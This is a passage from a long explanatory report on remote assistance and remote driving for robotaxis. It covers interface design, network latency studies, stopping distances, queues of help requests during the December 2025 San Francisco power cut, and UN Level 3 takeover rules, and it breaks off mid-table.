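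The label affects which licence an assistant needs and who is liable after a crash. Koopman himself does not want to blame every crash on poorly protected remote workers, some of them abroad. The company chooses what assistants are asked, what video they see, how they are trained and how much weight the ADS gives their answers, so it has far more control over the risk than they do.

### How an interface could catch a wrong answer

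The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake in Austin, so suggestions for preventing another one are inferences from a few published facts. A reasonable first step would be to split up the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?", because "No" could mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. If the assistant were asked about the bus, the lights and the stop arms separately, answering that a plainly visible school bus was not one would reveal a misunderstanding.

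An "unsure" button would help an assistant whose view was blocked or blurred, but the car would need a safe response to it, such as staying where it is and asking again. The NTSB does not say whether the agent in Austin had such a button. Waiting would have done little harm there, since the bus would eventually have folded its stop arms and left.

Strobing lights are dark between flashes, so a still image or jerky video could make an active signal look inactive to a remote assistant. Showing a short loop of recent video next to the live view would reduce that risk. A clock showing the age of each image would help an assistant who had rewound the recording and forgotten to return to the live view. The ADS could also request confirmation if the scene had changed since the assistant last looked.

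Assistants may take more care if they can see how the car will act on their answer. Zoox already shows the ADS's intended actions, and a Motional car sends its proposed plan. In Austin, a similar message might have shown the agent that the car would pass the bus if they answered "No".

Some wrong answers are much more dangerous than others. If a car waits for a bus whose signals are off, it delays a few people. If it passes one whose signals are on, it could kill a child. Let *p* be the probability that the signals are on. The car should go only if

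*p* × cost of passing wrongly < (1 − *p*) × cost of waiting needlessly

If passing wrongly is 1,000 times as costly as waiting needlessly, *p* has to be below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. One answer may not bring it that low. Suppose the ADS is 90% sure that the signals are on, and assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability is

*p* = (0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

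After the first "No", the signals would still have a 16% chance of being on. An ADS that simply accepted that answer would ignore its own evidence. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce the chance to about 0.4%, which is still too high. This figure also assumes that the two assistants make mistakes independently, but they might both misread the same poor video. With these invented numbers, the car should stay still until its own sensors detect that the signals are off.

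A second check takes longer, which may count against the assistant. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Speed is useful when a stopped car is blocking a junction, but a company could leave time out of the assistant's score when the car is waiting at a school bus.

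## How much delay can remote driving tolerate?

A remote assistant can take several seconds to answer because the ADS keeps driving, but a remote driver has to react faster because nothing else is steering. In experiments, people have driven slowly with a delay of about half a second, though they steered less smoothly and sometimes crashed. Mobile networks occasionally delay the video by several seconds, and no driver can compensate for that at city speeds.

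### Where half a second goes

Suppose a remote driver has to steer around a parked van. A camera on the car films the van, an onboard computer encodes the image, the mobile network carries it to the driver's station, and the station decodes and displays it. When the driver turns the wheel, the command crosses the network to the car, and a motor turns the front wheels. The loop delay is the total time these steps take, excluding the driver's reaction time. It includes network latency in both directions and the delays in the camera, screen and steering.

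Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the loop delay with motion sensors on both steering wheels and a light in front of the car's camera. The delay averaged 499 milliseconds on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg.

| Stage | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures and delivers the image | 120 ms |
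| Onboard computer processes and encodes it | 39 ms |
| Image crosses the network, one-way | 15 ms |
| Station decodes it | 11 ms |
| Screen displays it | 8 ms |
| Station reads the steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 ms |
| Command crosses the network, one-way | 10 ms |
| Car's steering responds | 270 ms |

The network accounts for about 25 milliseconds, or 5% of the total, so even a connection with no delay would leave a loop delay of more than 470 milliseconds. Switching from 4G to 5G saved less than 20 milliseconds. The camera and the steering account for most of the delay, although Provost and colleagues could only estimate those two delays by subtracting the other stages from the total. The car was parked during the test, and its brakes may respond faster or slower than its steering.

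Results from a moving car are similar but more variable. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, drove a modified Kia Soul remotely in the same city. The video took 202 milliseconds on average to travel from camera to screen, with peaks above 300, and the car sometimes took up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command. They judged the system safe only below 20 km/h.

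Some published figures are much lower because they cover only half the loop. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) measured a camera-to-screen delay of 150 to 160 milliseconds in a laboratory and added 18 to 20 milliseconds for 5G in Modena, Italy. They consider the total of 168 to 180 milliseconds suitable for remote driving, though it exceeds the target of 100 to 150 milliseconds that they cite. The total also excludes the command and steering delays. Adding the command-side delay of the Luxembourg car would bring the loop delay to about 480 milliseconds.

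### How far the car travels

In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 4.2 metres at 50 km/h and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. The full stopping distance also includes the distance travelled while the driver reacts and the car brakes. The table uses a reaction time of one second and a braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared.

| Part of the stop | At 10 mph (16 km/h) | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Loop delay of 0.3 s | 1.3 m | 4.2 m |
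| Driver's reaction | 4.5 m | 13.9 m |
| Braking | 1.7 m | 16.1 m |
| Total | 7.5 m | 34 m |

With the half-second loop delay measured in Luxembourg, the total stopping distances rise to about 8.4 and 37 metres, compared with 6.1 and 30 metres for a driver in the car. For a single emergency stop, the loop delay therefore adds less distance than the driver's own reaction does.

Steering suffers more because the driver has to correct it constantly. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the remote driver turns the wheel, but the picture shows no change for half a second. A driver who responds by turning further overcorrects, so the car swings past the middle of the lane and the driver has to steer back. Researchers therefore often measure the steering reversal rate, which is how many times a minute the driver switches from turning the wheel one way to turning it the other.

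### Why the median is misleading

In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) drove around Minneapolis about 70 times while sending recorded camera and sensor data over 5G. The streams were like those a remote driver would need, though nobody was driving remotely. For uncompressed frames from one front camera, the median one-way network delay was 73.5 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about a metre. But 8.7% of frames took more than 500 milliseconds.

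Long delays tended to occur together. They often came at a handover, when the car's connection switches from one base station to another, and were worst when several handovers followed in quick succession. In one test with three camera views, the delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds and stayed high for more than 30 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres in 4 seconds, so the remote driver would see the view from 56 metres back. Because frames queue behind one another, a short interruption can delay the video long after the signal recovers.

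Compression helped a great deal, and with an efficient video format only 0.487% of frames from the front camera took more than 100 milliseconds to be ready for display. That is still about 18 seconds of late video per hour. A driver may not notice late frames scattered across the hour, but if they all came together, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 240 metres on outdated images. The percentage is the same in both cases, so a company that wants to show its connection is safe should also publish how long its worst interruptions last.

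Sending the video over two networks can fill gaps where only one of them fails. Cauchi and colleagues sent every packet over both 5G and short-range roadside radio. The roadside radio was faster for 96.7% of the packets they compared, but it cut out abruptly where buildings blocked the signal or there were no units nearby. 5G covered the whole route but lost about 10% of packets in some places.

### Where the 300-millisecond figure comes from

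Markey's office based its warning about 300-millisecond delays on a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove a simulator with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. The driving tasks included bends, a pylon course and parking. The study is also part of a doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023).

*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that the 2019 study found no significant harm at 150 milliseconds and clearly worse driving at 300, particularly among the pylons. In simpler or slower tasks, drivers often coped with 300. The study therefore shows that driving gets worse somewhere between 150 and 300 milliseconds when the task is difficult, but it doesn't establish the delay at which remote driving becomes dangerous.

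Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' own experiment suggests that a sharp threshold at 300 milliseconds is unlikely. Their 25 participants drove a simulator through staged problems such as roadworks, a rolling obstacle and a faulty level crossing. The equipment already took 413 milliseconds to show the effect of a steering input on the screen, and the researchers added another 100 or 300 milliseconds. Even the shortest total delay was therefore longer than the longest one in the 2019 study, but participants could still drive, at average speeds of roughly 20 to 23 km/h.

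The remote drivers did not drive well enough for public roads. With 100 milliseconds of added delay and poor video, they crashed about 0.28 times per drive, or once in every three or four drives. With 300 milliseconds added, the crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but crashes were so rare that the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% lower to 7.5 times as high. Steering reversals increased more clearly.

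*Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) reports three simulator experiments and one with a real car. In *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six trained staff drove simulated cars with 51 other people as passengers, while another vehicle cut in.

| Experiment | Drivers and task | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
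| Neumeier and colleagues, 2019 | 28 people, simulated bends, pylons and parking | 0, 150 or 300 ms | Worse at 300 ms in difficult tasks |
| Jernberg and Andersson, simulators | 114 people, urban and rural roads with hazards | 74 to 289 ms in total | Manageable after some practice |
| Jernberg and Andersson, real car | 18 people, slalom, reversing and parking | 155, 295 or 495 ms round-trip | Most noticed a change at 495 ms |
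| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | 25 people, simulated problems at 20 to 23 km/h | About 500 to 700 ms in total | More steering reversals, unclear effect on crashes |
| Han and colleagues | 6 staff, simulated cut-ins | Under 50 or about 300 ms round-trip | More large steering inputs and lane crossings at 300 ms |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring delay differently. A delay of "300 milliseconds" may be a one-way latency, a round trip, or an amount added to the equipment's existing delay. The tasks also differ. Jernberg and Andersson found proposed limits in the literature from 170 milliseconds to 500 for simple tasks at low speed. They found agreement only that continuous driving is impossible above about 700 milliseconds.

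Practice can help people compensate for delay. Some of the drivers whom Jernberg and Andersson had told about the delay found that having already driven the route let them prepare for the slower brakes.

But drivers often don't realise that they need to compensate. Of the 88 people in Jernberg and Andersson's simulators who had not been told about the delay, only three mentioned it. Others blamed stiff brakes, sensitive steering or their own tiredness. Drivers may also fail to slow down. In a slalom described by Blissing and Bruzelius in *Effects of visual latency on vehicle driving behavior*, drivers responded to delayed images by steering more and leaving wider margins, but kept their speed. A remote-driving system cannot rely on the driver to notice the delay or slow down, so it should measure the delay and limit the car's speed itself.

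### Steady and varying delay

A steady delay is easier for drivers to learn than a changing one. If the car always responds a third of a second late, a driver can start each turn a third of a second early. When the delay keeps changing, the driver can't tell whether the car has failed to act on a command or hasn't received it yet.

Liu, Kwak and colleagues tested how delay affects remote driving in *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network* (2017), using 11 people and a one-tenth-scale car on a winding track. The speed limit was 3 km/h, equivalent to 30 km/h for a full-size car. In one condition, the network delay varied randomly around an average of 95 milliseconds, imitating a 4G network. In another, it stayed at 358 milliseconds, the longest delay the researchers had measured on a real drive.

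| Network delay | Lap time compared with no delay | Lane errors compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 358 ms | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Varying, 95 ms on average | 2 times | 3 times |

Drivers did better with the steady delay even though it was almost four times as long on average. This suggests that remote driving could be improved simply by holding back each video frame until it is as old as the slowest one is likely to be. Frames that arrive after 60 and 300 milliseconds would both appear 358 milliseconds after the camera captured them, so the driver would see smooth motion.

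The 2019 simulator study, however, found that varying delay did not consistently make driving worse. Liu and colleagues used unusually tight bends and no straight sections, which may have left drivers no time to recover from a jerky picture. Han and colleagues' study doesn't settle the question, because it combined a longer delay with variation of 100 milliseconds either way and a 2% loss of data. Any of the three could explain why drivers crossed lane markings about 60% more often, even before the other vehicle cut in.

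A system can reasonably hold frames back by 358 milliseconds to allow for late ones, but holding them back by 4 seconds would make the car undrivable all the time to hide a rare interruption. The system has to set a maximum age for frames and slow or stop the car when they exceed it.

### What a remote driver is missing

A driver in the car feels it brake and tilt, hears a siren behind, notices movement at the edge of their vision, and judges short distances partly by comparing what each eye sees. A remote driver loses all of this if the station has only one flat screen and no sound.

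The remote station can restore some of what a driver would sense in the car. Testouri and colleagues used a 49-inch curved screen, a steering wheel that pushed back against the driver's hands, and a seat that moved with the car. The moving seat may be the least useful of these at low speed. *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology, found that simulated motion brought no measurable advantage in slow driving. The result may not apply at higher speeds, where a driver might need to feel a skid or hard braking. Microphones can restore sound with far less data than video needs.

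Sending a wider view can increase delay. Fezeu and colleagues found that when they combined three camera views, 13% of frames took longer than 100 milliseconds with one streaming method and 3.6% with another that adapts to the network. Stronger compression would shorten those delays but blur the picture, and Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite research in which people reacted more slowly to heavily compressed images. The time saved in transmission can therefore be lost if the driver takes longer to recognize a pedestrian.

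Depth is even harder to convey. Laser sensors measure distance precisely, but in Minneapolis their raw data needed about 277 megabits a second, and the researchers' main network uploaded at an average of 78. Even after they thinned the data, it took a median of 2 seconds to arrive. It would be more practical for the car to calculate the important distances and send a few numbers, such as the gap to the nearest obstacle, for the station to draw over the video.

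### Taking the delay out of the steering

A predictive display shows drivers where the car will be when their next command takes effect. The car stamps each image with the time, its speed and its steering angle. The station works out how old the image is, adds the expected delay of the next command, and includes any commands that the driver has sent but cannot yet see. For a car travelling straight, the calculation is simple:

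distance ahead = speed × (age of image + delay of command)

At 10 mph (4.47 m/s), the Luxembourg car travels 4.47 × (0.193 + 0.306), or about 2.2 metres, during its delays. The display draws an outline of the car that far ahead of the camera's position in the image. The outline moves as soon as the driver turns the wheel, so the driver is less tempted to turn it further.

This works for the car's own movement because the station knows the commands, but it does not show a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb after the camera captured the image. The outline also becomes wrong when the network delay changes suddenly. Han and colleagues recommend predictive displays but have not yet tested one with their drivers. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes an experiment with a related method, in which nine people each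 drove 11 tasks three times. A run was invalid if the vehicle rolled over, left the road for 5 seconds or averaged less than 18 km/h, so the results would leave out some of the worst failures.

Another method is to send the car a path instead of a stream of steering angles. The driver draws a line or chooses a direction and speed, and the car calculates a trajectory and follows it using its own sensors. The car makes the small steering corrections itself instead of receiving them over the network, so a half-second delay cannot make the driver over-correct. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), an operator set the direction and desired speed while the system planned the trajectory. The car still strayed further from its lane position as speed and latency rose, but much less than it did without this help.

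An obstacle can still appear on a path after the driver draws it, so the car has to check the path against current sensor data, as it does with a path from a remote assistant. If something is in the way, the car can brake without waiting for the network.

The check is weakest in some of the situations where people need remote driving most. If a car is stuck because its software has misclassified a plastic bag as a rock, the same software may block the remote driver from passing. The company can let the driver override the check, but then nothing protects against the driver misreading the video. Keeping the car at walking pace during an override would at least limit the harm.

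### How slowly should the car go?

Neumeier's thesis proposes software that recommends lower speeds as latency rises, based on braking distance, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the sharpness of bends. The braking part can be illustrated with the earlier assumptions. A driver in the car can stop from 50 km/h within 30 metres. For a remote driver to stop within the same distance, the speed *v* must satisfy

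*v* × (1 + loop delay) + *v*² ÷ 12 = 30

The maximum safe speed for a remotely driven car falls from about 43 km/h with a loop delay of 0.5 seconds to about 20 km/h with a delay of 4 seconds. If the network suddenly slows while a car is travelling at 43 km/h, the car is already going too fast. A company can reduce this risk by setting speeds according to the worst delays it has measured on a road, and by allowing remote driving only where the connection is reliable.

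Tesla sets stricter speed limits of 2 mph for taking control and 10 mph afterwards. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, the system also requires direct control to begin from a standstill, limits acceleration, and checks connection quality and the vehicle's condition before accepting commands. Starting from a standstill removes the most hurried part of a takeover, because the operator can study the scene before the car moves.

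Tesla has not disclosed its loop delay. If it were half a second, a car at 10 mph would need about 8.4 metres to stop for a hazard that only the operator had noticed. That is short enough for carefully moving a stranded car out of a junction, but too long if a child runs out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, in which case the onboard sensors would have to detect the child.

Some companies use remote driving as a core part of their service rather than as a last resort. In 2024, the German company Vay launched a commercial service in Las Vegas in which a remote driver brings an empty rental car to a customer, who then drives it. The remote driver has to use ordinary streets, so a 10 mph limit would be impractical.

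*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 cases in Las Vegas in which a safety driver inside the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance, and it recommends targeted training. The number of cases is not a failure rate, but the cases show that a working connection does not guarantee good driving.

### When the connection fails

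If the commands stop, the car has to act by itself. The usual design is a timer that restarts whenever a valid command arrives and applies the brakes if it runs out. The Luxembourg system sends a command every 10 milliseconds, so a 300-millisecond timer would tolerate about 30 missing commands in a row. After the last command, a car at 10 mph would travel 3 metres before it stopped, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 20 metres.

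A very short timer would make the car brake hard at many handovers, which could cause a rear-end collision, while a long one would let the car keep following an old command, perhaps driving straight where the road bends. The car could slow gently at first, then brake to a stop if the connection doesn't return. Tesla's letter describes checks before the car accepts commands, but not what the car does if the connection fails during a manoeuvre.

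A timer that checks only whether commands arrive won't detect delayed video. In Minneapolis, commands took a median of 17 milliseconds to reach the car because they are tiny and travel in the direction that mobile networks handle best. The video travels the other way and needs far more capacity, so a driver could be sending prompt commands while watching a picture several seconds old. The station can attach to each command the capture time of the image on the driver's screen. The car can then reject commands based on images that are too old.

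Stopping is also not always safe. A car with a working ADS may be able to pull over after it loses its remote driver, but one whose sensors have failed may only be able to brake in its lane. That usually just causes a delay at walking pace in a car park, but on a motorway it leaves a stationary vehicle in live traffic, like those the two Fords hit.

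## What happens when many cars ask for help at once?

A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, but a remote assistant who answers short questions can serve dozens. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This ratio works as long as each car rarely needs help and different cars need it at different times. The second condition failed in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left hundreds of cars facing dark traffic signals on the same evening.

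### What the ratio leaves out

The 3,000 vehicles include cars that are charging or under repair, so each agent covers fewer than 43 cars on the road. The agents also hold different certifications, so they are not interchangeable. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a senior US team handles collisions and dealings with the police. A queue can therefore form for one kind of request while other agents are free.

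Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* cites Waymo's ratio of agents to cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It contrasts Waymo with China, where regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. The Chinese figure was a legal minimum, so it doesn't show how often those cars needed help. Waymo's ratio shows only that requests are few enough, or short enough, for about 70 people to manage on a normal day.

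*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put Waymo's fast-growing fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October. At February's ratio of agents to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 467 agents on duty. Waymo expects staffing to grow more slowly than mileage because better software has reduced the number of requests per mile. Slower staffing growth saves money on a normal day, but it leaves fewer agents per car when something unusual affects a whole city.

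### How a queue gets out of hand

Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds to answer a request. One agent then handles 3 requests a minute, and 70 agents handle 210. If 3,000 cars on the road each send one request every 20 minutes, the agents receive 150 requests a minute, which keeps 50 of them busy on average.

When requests are independent, the standard deviation of the number of busy agents is roughly the square root of the average, here about 7. Seventy agents is therefore almost three standard deviations above the average need. Erlang C, a standard formula for queues with random arrivals, predicts that only about 1 request in 200 would wait for a free agent. This result depends on sharing the agents among all the cars. If each agent served only their own 43 cars, about 70% of requests would arrive while that agent was busy with another car.

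Now suppose that a shared problem makes every car ask for help after only 5 minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 210 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 3,000 ÷ 210 = 14.3 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes driving and the rest stopped:

time stopped per request = 3,000 ÷ 210 − 5 ≈ 9.3 minutes

| Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
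|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 seconds | About 50 |
| 10 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 900 |
| 5 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 1,950 |
| 2 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 2,580 |

When cars ask for help four times as often, they wait about 28 times as long for each answer. Waits become a problem when the driving time between requests falls below about 14 minutes, not far from the normal 20. Until then, the average response time would give managers little warning.

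The example assumes that every car stops and waits for an answer. In normal service, Waymo's ADS resolves most of its questions before an agent replies, which shortens the queue. The example also leaves out cars that ask for help because a stopped car is blocking them, and these would lengthen the queue.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

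Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, give a detailed record. One is from Waymo (2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), also presents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car |
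| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stalled cars |

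Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of these stops were due to ordinary traffic rather than the queue. The figure counts stops rather than cars, although the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand.

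Waymo has not published how long its cars waited for answers that evening. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, it also declined to disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators its fleet had. The clearest waiting times therefore come from phone calls to the company. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

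The city counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. These figures probably understate the disruption, because city workers had more urgent work than recording stalled robotaxis.

Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo later blamed the backlog of requests for help. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. His view is mostly persuasive, since the requests had surged almost an hour before Waymo suspended the service. But the software also contributed by making cars wait at junctions for an answer they might not have needed.

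The harm from a slow answer depends on where the car waits. A truck that has pulled off the freeway can wait for an hour without blocking anyone. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. A long queue for help tests whether a car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

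### How quickly can an assistant understand a new scene?

The 20-second answer time in the example is an assumption, and small changes to it matter. If answers took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle only 140 requests a minute, which is less than the ordinary demand of 150. Each car would then stop for about 1.4 minutes per request.

Research on drivers suggests that 20 seconds is often realistic but sometimes too short. The review *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the vehicles. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. Other studies found that drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of hidden or developing hazards, and about 12 seconds to feel safe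 taking over manual control.

These tasks all differ somewhat from remote assistance. An agent who only has to confirm that a signal is dark doesn't need to know the speed of every car, but an agent who proposes a path through a junction may need longer than someone watching a motorway. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked ten people to watch driving videos and describe what was happening and what could happen next. The spoken answers show what people notice without prompting, but not how quickly they could give a car safe advice.

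People work more slowly when they handle several cars at once. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. Between one and four cars asked for help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. They could handle several requests, but their performance got worse. In pilot tests, four requests at once were already highly demanding.

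The method of guidance also affected how many requests people could resolve. Participants either chose from paths that the system suggested, placed points for the car to follow, or drew the route with the mouse. They preferred choosing a path, and resolved the fewest requests when drawing. The number of inputs each method required helps to explain this. If participants didn't zoom out, each car needed at least three path choices, seven sets of points or ten drawn routes. With four cars, that is one input every 10 seconds when choosing paths and one every 3 seconds when drawing.

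The experiment does not isolate the effect of switching between cars, because four simultaneous requests meant more switching but also only 30 seconds per car instead of 120. The participants were not professional operators and faced no network delay. Agents in Waymo's pool receive a new request after finishing the last one, so they don't handle four scenes at once, but they still start each one afresh.

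Overloaded agents may accept requests as quickly as usual but take longer to resolve them. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), participants with a second task took longer to resolve requests but not significantly longer to react to them. A company that measured only how quickly agents accepted requests could therefore miss the slowdown. Errors are even harder to monitor, because a hurried agent who gives a wrong answer may look efficient.

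Better alerts might help somewhat. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested people supervising ground and aerial vehicles. Vibration, alone or with visual signals, improved their ratings of their own situation awareness without adding to their workload. But people who feel more aware may not answer more accurately, and monitoring for hazards differs from answering a queue of questions.

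### Ways to shorten the queue

The simplest remedy is spare staff. Suppose 500 extra requests arrive at once while other cars keep sending 150 a minute. Seventy agents can handle only 60 more requests a minute than that, so they need about 8 minutes to clear the backlog. A hundred agents can handle 150 more and need just over 3 minutes, but on most days half of them would be idle.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) developed a method for staffing a centre where requests arrive in large batches. In their model, one car's request becomes a batch because software simulates many situations the car might face and sends them to different people. They found that such a centre would still be much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. In San Francisco, the batch came from many cars with the same problem, but in both cases a company has to plan for the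 size of its largest batches as well as for average demand.

Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are, and can bring in more staff, move requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo has also expanded its ability to add staff in a crisis, but the company gave no numbers. Reducing the number of cars helps only if it happens early. In San Francisco, reports of stalled cars peaked after Waymo suspended its service, because the cars were still on the streets and had to park or return to depots.

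Adding remote agents does not help when a car has no power to move. During holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Those cars needed tow trucks or staff on the street, which can become a second bottleneck in the same traffic jam.

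Triage means answering the most urgent requests first instead of the oldest. If 10 requests a minute came from cars blocking railway lines or emergency routes, three or four agents could handle them almost immediately, even while other cars waited for nine minutes. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system. Under triage, a misclassified request may wait much longer than it would have in a simple queue.

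Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the power cut. If car A cannot move until car B does, answering A's request doesn't help until someone has helped B. Software that treats every car as independent may not account for this, so the triage system needs to track which cars are blocking others.

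Grouping related requests lets an agent answer once for many cars. If 100 cars ask whether the signals in a district are dark, one person could confirm the power cut for all of them. But a mistake would then reach every car. If 2% of answers are wrong, separate answers would misinform about two of the 100 cars. A shared answer would also misinform two on average, but with a 2% chance of misinforming all 100. A district-wide answer can also be wrong at a single junction where the power has returned or a police officer is directing traffic.

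Waymo has adopted a form of grouping that also lets the cars make more decisions themselves. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

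This change should prevent the same backlog, and the 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars usually handle dark signals well. But Waymo has not said how many of those crossings followed a human confirmation. If the cars asked mainly at the most confusing junctions, the change removes a check at those junctions. It also addresses a problem that Waymo has already met, whereas an earthquake could block roads, damage signals and cut connections all at once. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes the robotics researcher Missy Cummings as calling for backup remote operations in case of catastrophic failure.

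### The ambulance in Austin

A car can need urgent help even when the queue is short. Early one Sunday in March 2026, a Waymo car was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. It stopped sideways across the road while attempting a U-turn, blocking an ambulance on its way to the shooting.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs what happened from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

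It is unclear whether the car had requested remote help. If it had, the request might have concerned only how to finish the turn, which software that sorts requests by type would treat as routine. The situation was urgent because of the ambulance behind the car. Triage that relies on the car's request can therefore miss the most important fact, even when plenty of agents are available.

The system could raise a request's priority when the car's microphones detect a siren or its cameras detect flashing lights. People outside the car also need a quick way to call for help. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo car to make it contact support. A prankster could do the same, so a knock alone is weak evidence of an emergency.

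A call from an emergency dispatcher is much stronger evidence, but in San Francisco those calls went to a hotline with its own queue. The city says that in an earlier incident, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor. If the system could attach a dispatcher's report directly to the car concerned and move that car's request to the front of the queue, an agent could start work on it while the dispatcher was still on the phone.

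## What do laws and safety ratings require?

The rules are much more exact for a driver inside the car than for someone assisting it remotely. A Level 3 car approved under United Nations rules must normally give its driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts to stop by itself, but the UN's new rules for driverless cars do not yet define remote assistance. Countries apply these rules under a 1958 treaty that, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, lets manufacturers sell automated cars from one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not members.

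### Ten seconds at Level 3

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and sometimes change lanes, at up to 130 km/h on motorways and similar roads. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. A driver counts as available only if the car has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control. A driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h just after the car detects both signs could therefore still count as available for up to 30 seconds.

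| Time since the driver fell asleep | What the car does |
|---|---|
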